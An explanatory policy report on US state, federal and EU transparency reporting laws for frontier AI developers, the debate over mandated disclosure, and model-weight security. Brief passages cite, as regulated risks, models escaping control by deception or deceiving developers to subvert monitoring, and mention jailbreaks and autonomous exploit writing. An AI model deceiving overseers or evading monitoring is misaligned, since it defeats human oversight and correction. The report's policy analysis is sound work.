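# Costs and benefits of transparency reporting requirements for developers of dual-use AI models

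## What developers of dual-use models must report, and to whom

Transparency reporting requirements legally oblige the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government body how they test their models, how they protect them from theft, and what goes wrong. The US federal government began collecting such reports in January 2024 and revoked the order behind them a year later. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, legislators in Illinois have passed a third, and the European Union covers much the same models under its AI Act. Supporters argue that reporting reveals risks outsiders have no other way of seeing, while opponents object to the cost of compliance and warn that publishing security measures could help thieves. Much of this disagreement depends on what the laws require companies to report, which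 is narrower than the laws' titles suggest.

### Model weights, dual-use models and the 10^26 threshold

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Finding good values takes specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying them does not. Reporting laws single out weights because someone who steals the file can run the model on other hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can train it further to remove the developer's safeguards.

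A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and shows, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health (Federal Register, 2024). The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model still meets the definition if it comes with safeguards against those uses.

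This definition makes an awkward legal trigger because it depends on what a model can do, which a developer learns only by training and testing it. The laws therefore use a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A company budgets its compute in advance and can count it afterwards. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because real training runs fall short of that maximum.

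In September 2024, the 10^26 threshold was above virtually every model in use. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well resourced. California's legislature kept 10^26 in its 2025 law, SB 53, for a similar reason. It explained in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, considering whether developers can apply them before training starts and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first criterion well and the second tolerably.

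Training compute is a poor indicator of danger. A small model trained on the right data may be more hazardous than a huge general one, so the 2023 executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 53 has no such threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller models could one day pose catastrophic risks, but left the matter to later legislation. The law would also cover a harmless model if it were large enough, because it defines a "frontier model" as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of capability. The categories "frontier" and "dual-use" therefore overlap heavily but are not the same.

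A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. In California, a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Public disclosure, confidential reports and incident reports

Public disclosure is information that a developer must publish. It usually consists of a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a shorter report for each new model. Confidential reports go to a government body, which keeps them from the public. Incident reports notify the government of a serious event, such as a developer losing control of a model. The deadline for an incident report runs from when the developer learns of the event.

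Incident reports are also mostly confidential. Confidentiality matters a good deal for security information, because a description precise enough to help a regulator may also help an attacker. Developers file these reports after an incident, whereas they file all others on a schedule or when they launch a product.

### The 2023 order and the rule that never took effect

Executive Order 14110 relied only on confidential reports. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. On 26 January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a standing rule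 to replace the one-off survey.

Under the rule, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the hardware threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

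The questions had to address four topics, and BIS could go beyond them:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures that protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did in response;
- anything else bearing on the models' safety and reliability or on national security.

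All the reported information was to stay inside government, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The Federal Register text estimates the reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It sets no deadline for reporting a theft or an accident, so BIS would have learned of one through its regular questions, if at all.

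President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. That ended the only federal reporting scheme aimed at these models. States then introduced their own requirements, which differ from the federal scheme in that most of what a developer must produce is public.

### The laws as they stand in December 2026

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, but it was still awaiting the governor's signature in the middle of that year. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison published by Future of Privacy Forum at that time, finds the same core requirements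 in all three: a published framework, a transparency report with each model and prompt notice of incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How often | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework reviewed yearly; report at each release; risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
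| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, ownership filings | Public; Department of Financial Services | Framework reviewed yearly; report at each release; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | As New York, plus independent audits | Public; state agencies | As New York for frameworks, releases and incidents | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Unsigned in mid-2026 |
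| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; fuller duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold; report at each release; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

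The state laws resemble one another because the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of developments up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's legislature also found that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

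SB 53, which the other state laws closely resemble, is built around "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A developer's risk assessments need to cover only these dangers. Incident reports use a separate definition, which is wider in places and includes a theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures even one person.

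A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, the risks of using its own models internally, and the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights. The law requires a description of the company's approach but prescribes no particular level of protection, so a developer with weak security could comply by describing that security accurately. However, a developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

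The transparency report that an ordinary frontier developer publishes with each new model need only contain a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. Developers may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the section does not require them to send it to the state.

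Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including unreleased ones. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

The same is true of incident reports, which every frontier developer must file within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary.

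Under the text as enacted, which AGORA reproduces, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If intruders copied a leading model's weights and did nothing with them for a year, the developer would have no duty to report the theft during that year, even though a government would want an early warning. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring does count without injury, provided the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum reads the New York and Illinois definitions as also depending on actual harm.

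Enforcement of SB 53 is also narrow. Only the Attorney General can sue, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no fine under that section for violating them.

New York and Illinois make some of these requirements stricter. Both cut the incident deadline to 72 hours, raise the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, and require large frontier developers to keep current filings with state agencies on who owns them. Illinois goes furthest on verification. Its bill, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits, while California requires them only to describe how they use outside assessors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill (July 2026) already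 groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "State frontier-safety statutes".

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. SB 53 does not require developers to maintain adequate cybersecurity.

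The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before release, and publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harms within 15. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the five-day deadline applies even if no one was hurt. European regulators therefore stand to learn more about such thefts than Californian regulators. Because the Code limits what signatories have to publish, the public may learn less about other matters in Europe than in California.

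### What is proposed, and what is voluntary

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. Its stated aim, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), is a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months:

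| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration; quarterly internal-risk summaries |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body, reporting at least every six months |

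The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring much of California's SB 53 into federal law, with several changes. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no injury follows. The reporting period would begin when the developer reasonably believes the incident occurred. A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would also have to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, whereas California lets each company describe its own approach.

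The bill's maximum penalty for breaching the reporting duties is $1 million per violation, the same as California's, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a failure that lasts a month could cost $30 million. The highest civil penalty, $10 million per violation per day, would apply to developers that defy an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so extending coverage to smaller models that turn out to be dangerous would require a new act of Congress.

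In return for these duties, developers would get relief from some state requirements. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it arguable whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets, so the sponsors' intention is clear. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and procurement rules. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

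An earlier discussion draft from the same two sponsors would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, but Section 9 has no expiry date. SB 53 already yields where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule instead.

None of this is close to enactment. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its July referral. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

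The White House has meanwhile taken a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

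Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. A company that misses this deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum oversight standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an account of the White House announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The first board reviews are also set for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

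## The purposes of transparency requirements in AI regulation

The argument for reporting laws starts from the premise, which few critics dispute, that the company building a frontier model knows more about its risks than anyone outside. The company runs the tests, sees the failures and can use the model internally before the public hears of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) bases its case for disclosure on this information asymmetry. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, a less demanding bill than SB 1047, draws on the report's principles.

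Bommasani and colleagues concede that developers do not fully understand their own models. A reporting law can therefore only make them disclose what they have found out. If a company has never tested whether its model helps with virology, it has nothing to report on that subject unless the law also requires testing.

Disclosure reduces harm only if somebody acts on the information. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard's Kennedy School, describes a cycle in which people change their behaviour in response to new information, and the companies that disclosed it then change theirs to stay competitive. That account mainly concerns consumers and voters, few of whom will ever read a frontier safety framework. For AI, each purpose therefore needs its own account of who reads the report and what they can do in response.

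### Who has to act on a report

The main purpose of the reporting scheme under the 2023 executive order was to inform the government about what models can do. If a developer's tests show that a new model can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs power grids, officials who learn this before release can warn utilities and help them patch, leaving fewer targets for an attacker who later uses the model. Bommasani and colleagues add more routine uses, such as checking a model before an agency buys it and directing a small enforcement staff to the companies that most need attention. These uses all require officials who can interpret the results and have the power to act on them. California's SB 53 gives officials little of that power. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the law does not oblige a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic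 risk, even when the developer finds it in a model already on the market.

Reports can also supply evidence for later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures." Singer was also a lead writer of the California report. The idea is that legislators who don't yet know which safeguards work can compare what a handful of companies report, then require the ones that work. The reports prevent little harm in the meantime, and they provide no further benefit if the legislature never acts.

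Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that delay can be harmful. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's runaway program, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to the incident but did not address the internet's insecure design, and its flaws were effectively locked in by the time the internet was a commercial network. A legislature that spends years gathering evidence about AI may likewise finish too late for that evidence to be useful.

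Another purpose is to make developers' promises enforceable. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, the governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments before SB 53. The law made the published framework binding, and a large developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can sue developers that violate these requirements, and the prospect of a public lawsuit and a fine gives managers a reason to finish the promised tests when a launch is running late.

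Punishing companies for breaking their commitments achieves less if the law sets no minimum for what they must commit to. ARI notes that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from stating that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The penalties also give a company's lawyers a reason to draft vague commitments.

Published reports could let outsiders compare developers. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" in which verified reports show which companies test thoroughly, and careless companies attract scrutiny and have to improve. Buyers, though, have little reason to choose a model for its lower catastrophic risk. A bank that picks the more carefully tested of two models pays for safety that mostly benefits people who are not its customers. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society, whereas a driver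 in one of their historical examples can put on a seat belt. Investors have a somewhat better reason to compare developers, since a disaster could ruin the company they own. Researchers may be the most useful readers, because they can spot a weak test, repeat it on the released model and publish the result, which embarrasses the developer even if no customers leave.

Incident reports warn other developers about failures. A developer that discovers a failure tells an agency, which alerts other developers so they can fix the same flaw before it causes a second accident. This could plausibly work for AI because models share weaknesses. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on models from several companies. In aviation, NASA runs a similar scheme, collecting confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

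Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to define incidents narrowly at first, because too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones, and to widen the definition as they learn. They also warn that compliance is sometimes low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. California started with a narrow definition in SB 53. Singer and Phillips-Robins observe that it is much narrower than in earlier drafts of the bill, which spares companies work but may leave governments less able to address future harms. Warnings also reach other developers slowly, because a yearly summary comes too late to help one whose model has a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

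The last stated purpose is public trust. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI, 17% pessimistic, 27% optimistic and 11% excited. They hope that well-designed policy will reassure people who are worried. If people see that companies disclose risks and that somebody checks, they may adopt useful products sooner. But trust reduces harm only when the products are actually safe. A polished report from a careless company would make matters worse, and Bommasani and colleagues caution that readers may mistake the results of pre-release tests for assurances of safety.

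Reporting requirements can be useful even if nobody outside the company reads the reports. Eric Orts, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that a duty to produce information can prompt a firm to review itself. A developer that must summarise the risks of its internal models every three months has to make somebody responsible for knowing those risks. This may be the most dependable effect of the confidential reports, since the state doesn't have to do anything with them. But the reports would achieve very little if the company didn't take them seriously and staff just refilled a template each quarter.

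### What the tobacco and fossil-fuel cases show

Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" because it matters for the accountability it makes possible, and it often falls short without independent checks. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers would publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release testing and how people use their models. They would publish this information by default, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms, but would report confidentially to government or certified auditors in some cases. Whistleblowers and outside researchers would do some of the checking, with legal protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that safety research requires, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed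 a letter asking for a safe harbour for this work.

Advocates of transparency requirements cite the tobacco industry as their main evidence that companies will not volunteer bad news. By the 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the federal government first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied for a single line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Litigation eventually forced them to release their internal documents. In 1998, the four largest companies signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, with payments over the first 25 years estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion.

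The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer told the Institute's internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the climate risks of burning more fossil fuel.

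The tobacco and ExxonMobil cases show that a company can understand a hazard from its own research and tell the public something else. They are much weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm, because governments already had much of the information they needed. A US Surgeon General's report had linked smoking to cancer by 1964, and independent academics' climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. The industries still delayed action by spreading doubt and, in tobacco's case, lobbying. A reporting duty would have made it harder for the companies to contradict their own findings, but nobody can say how much sooner stronger rules would have followed. Both industries are also notorious for concealment, so their conduct does not show how common concealment is.

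Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also give pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as more positive examples. Governments set safety requirements in all three cases, so the examples support minimum standards at least as well as they support disclosure.

The same authors list six objections to transparency and answer each:

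- Privacy: most of the information they want developers to publish contains no personal data.
- Security: developers can describe general risks publicly, and should give details of a specific vulnerability first to those who can fix it.
- Trade secrets: developers can publish what competitors already know, and send sensitive material to government confidentially.
- Free speech: American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than a duty to give subjective opinions.
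- Innovation: companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it costs them less than creating it would.
- "Transparency washing", in which publication becomes a substitute for change: public disclosure helps outsiders hold companies to account, especially if government plans in advance how it will use the information.

These answers rest on a claim that the industry is not at the Pareto frontier, the point beyond which more transparency must reduce security, secrecy or speed. Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" this but do not measure it. The claim is plausible for basic facts that some companies publish and others withhold without obvious reason, but less obviously true of how a developer guards its weights. The answer on free speech also fits some disclosures better than others, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a more contested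 judgement than how much sugar is in a biscuit.

### Whether mandated disclosure works at all

Two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider, make the broadest case against mandated disclosure, though they write mostly about mortgages, surgery and online contracts. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examines laws that require specialists to give non-specialists standard information for a decision, and concludes that the technique "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". Such a law fails unless lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice, understand and use it. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that disclosures compete for attention. For example, an American regulator designed an excellent mortgage form, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also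 argue that disclosure displaces better regulation, and Ben-Shahar notes that such mandates pass almost unopposed.

The problem of overloaded readers mostly disappears when the readers are officials and specialists following a handful of companies. Ben-Shahar argues, however, that expert intermediaries who advise the public are largely a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work. That is true for a toaster, which a reviewer can buy and test, and partly true for a released AI model, which outsiders can pay to test. But no reviewer can buy an unreleased model or observe how a developer uses it internally. If Ben-Shahar is right about intermediaries, reporting laws do the most good when they cover what outsiders cannot test, and California's public transparency reports, which concern released models, matter less than its confidential summaries.

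The warning that transparency requirements can drive out better regulation is harder to dismiss, since SB 53 followed the veto of a stricter bill. But it is uncertain whether SB 53 displaced a stricter law, because the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law.

*TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the two professors' later book, accepts much of their evidence but rejects their conclusion. Their criticism applies to disclosures meant to improve careful individual decisions. Others influence behaviour directly, as graphic warnings on cigarette packs do, and Bubb would test each kind empirically instead of presuming that all fail. Orts's counterexamples are energy-efficiency labels, greenhouse-gas reporting, certified company accounts, and the reports that the largest banks make to the Federal Reserve. The banks are the closest parallel to frontier developers because there are few of them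 and a specialist regulator reads their reports, but Orts calls that scheme only "potentially successful".

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 transparency policies and concludes that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. It finds that they succeed when the information is accurate, when the rules stay ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and when they serve the needs of ordinary citizens.

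### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to AI, and one of its co-authors, Bommasani, is an advocate of transparency. The paper examines laws on training data, chiefly the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. It finds three mistaken assumptions, each of which leaves a gap between what a law is meant to achieve and what it does achieve.

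The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. A patient cannot tell from that statement whether a model was trained on her own medical records. She would need to search the dataset for them, and no current policy gives her that access. A safety law has the same gap if it aims to keep model weights secure but only requires developers to describe their security.

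The enforcement gap is the difference between a legal duty to disclose and truthful compliance with it. Reformers often propose "nutrition facts" for AI, so Shen and colleagues look at how nutrition labels fared. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency nevertheless abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it secured only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the state would probably enforce it through a law that caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books could lose far more than that in a copyright suit, so it may be rational to stay silent. SB 53 names an enforcer and sets much larger fines, but developers have the same incentive wherever an honest safety report would help someone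 sue them.

Accurate disclosure may not change behaviour, a problem known as the impact gap. Readers may not understand the disclosures. They may also have no better product to switch to, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies may technically comply in ways that help nobody. After the United States required food labels to disclose sesame, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because producers were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for under-reporting it. Similarly, an AI developer could list every conceivable danger in a safety report without indicating which ones it takes seriously.

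Shen and colleagues' advice on training data also applies to safety testing, although the two subjects differ and the researchers do not claim to have measured how often these gaps occur. They want legislators to choose one clear goal per disclosure, standardise the format, and assign enforcement to a properly funded agency. They also advise against requiring statements that nobody can verify, unless the law creates the means to verify them.

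### Too little regulation, or too much

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argues that transparency is a first step but is not enough on its own. SB 53 lets companies decide what to commit to and gives the state no systematic way to check that they keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Its definitions would also become outdated quickly in a federal statute, because Congress can take years to make even an uncontroversial change. The law provides no emergency powers if a report reveals an imminent danger. ARI wants a federal agency that can set standards, adjust the law's coverage and respond to emergencies.

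The text of the law supports this argument, which was made before anyone could observe the law's effects. Illinois's bill and the federal FRONTIER Act would supply some of what ARI finds missing. The best reply to ARI is that requiring verification now may be premature. Commenters on a draft of the California report pointed out that AI auditing is immature, with few agreed standards and limited access for evaluators. Requiring verification before anyone can do it well may produce certificates that mean little, which would be worse than unverified reports if readers trusted them more.

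The argument against transparency requirements is that existing law and voluntary publication suffice. Other commenters on the draft stressed that AI companies already publish safety reports and documentation, and cooperate far more than tobacco or oil companies did. Courts can also apply existing tort, contract and criminal law to new technologies. Bommasani and colleagues note that the author of the Morris worm was convicted under a 1986 computer-crime statute, although the internet had no dedicated regulator. Since SB 53 largely requires what major companies were already doing, it may change less than its supporters suggest, but it should also cost those companies little.

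Relying on lawsuits and voluntary publication has two weaknesses. Lawsuits generally follow injury, and the national tobacco settlement came more than 40 years after the first strong evidence of harm. That delay would be intolerable for a risk that could kill thousands of people at once. Companies that publish voluntarily can stop when it no longer suits them, and the developer least inclined to publish may be the one whose risks outsiders most need to know about. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for developers that would otherwise disclose little or stop disclosing, and weak for those that would publish the same documents anyway.

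### How to tell whether each purpose is being met

Counting published documents cannot settle these disputes, because every purpose depends on what someone does after reading. Each one implies a different observation.

| Purpose | What one would observe if reporting achieved it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Informing government | Officials change a purchase, a defensive plan or an investigation because of something they learned from a report | Reports arrive on time |
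| Evidence for later rules | Legislators or agencies rely on reported facts when they add, drop or rewrite a requirement | A growing archive of reports |
| Enforceable promises | Frameworks contain specific commitments, and developers keep them or face action when they don't | Every large developer has a framework |
| Comparing developers | Buyers, investors or researchers use comparable reports, and weaker developers improve in response | Many people download the reports |
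| Warning others | Another developer fixes a flaw after a warning, and the same failure becomes rarer | Developers file many incident reports |
| Public trust | Trust rises in developers whose statements survive outside checks and falls in the others | Approval of the whole industry rises |

Outsiders can make some of these observations, for example by reading whether a framework contains a commitment specific enough that they could tell if the developer broke it, but they cannot see whether a confidential report changed an official's decision unless the agency says so. Incident counts are ambiguous even to the agency that receives them, since a year without reports could mean that no incidents occurred, that the definition excluded the ones that did, or that developers failed to report them.

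## What disclosing security measures for model weights should achieve

Thieves can also read a published description of how a developer guards its model weights, a drawback that most other disclosures lack. SB 53 nevertheless requires large frontier developers to publish one, while the 2023 federal scheme would have collected a more detailed version in confidence. Judging either approach requires knowing how much harm a theft could do and whether the information would help defenders more than attackers.

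### Why a stolen copy matters

A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If it finds a flaw in its safeguards, it can fix the flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it cannot recall the weights once the thief has passed them on.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are worth more to a thief than anything else a developer holds. They combine the results of the computing power, data and research that went into the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are now old, but theft is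 attractive because using a stolen model costs so much less than training one. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but developers find that harder to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

RAND counts at least one leak, and perhaps two, that put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Those models were far weaker than today's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, at a cost that could be under $50 a run. Developers have withheld systems like this or released them only with strong restrictions,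 and a theft would bypass those limits.

The harm from stolen weights depends on the model and on who steals it. Theft of a weak model does little harm, and a stolen strong model gives the thief less advantage once anyone can download a comparable one. The argument for protecting weights is therefore strongest for a few models at any one time, during the months or years before anything as dangerous is freely available.

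### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and asked the experts which kinds of attacker could use each one. It then defined five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
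|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
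| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

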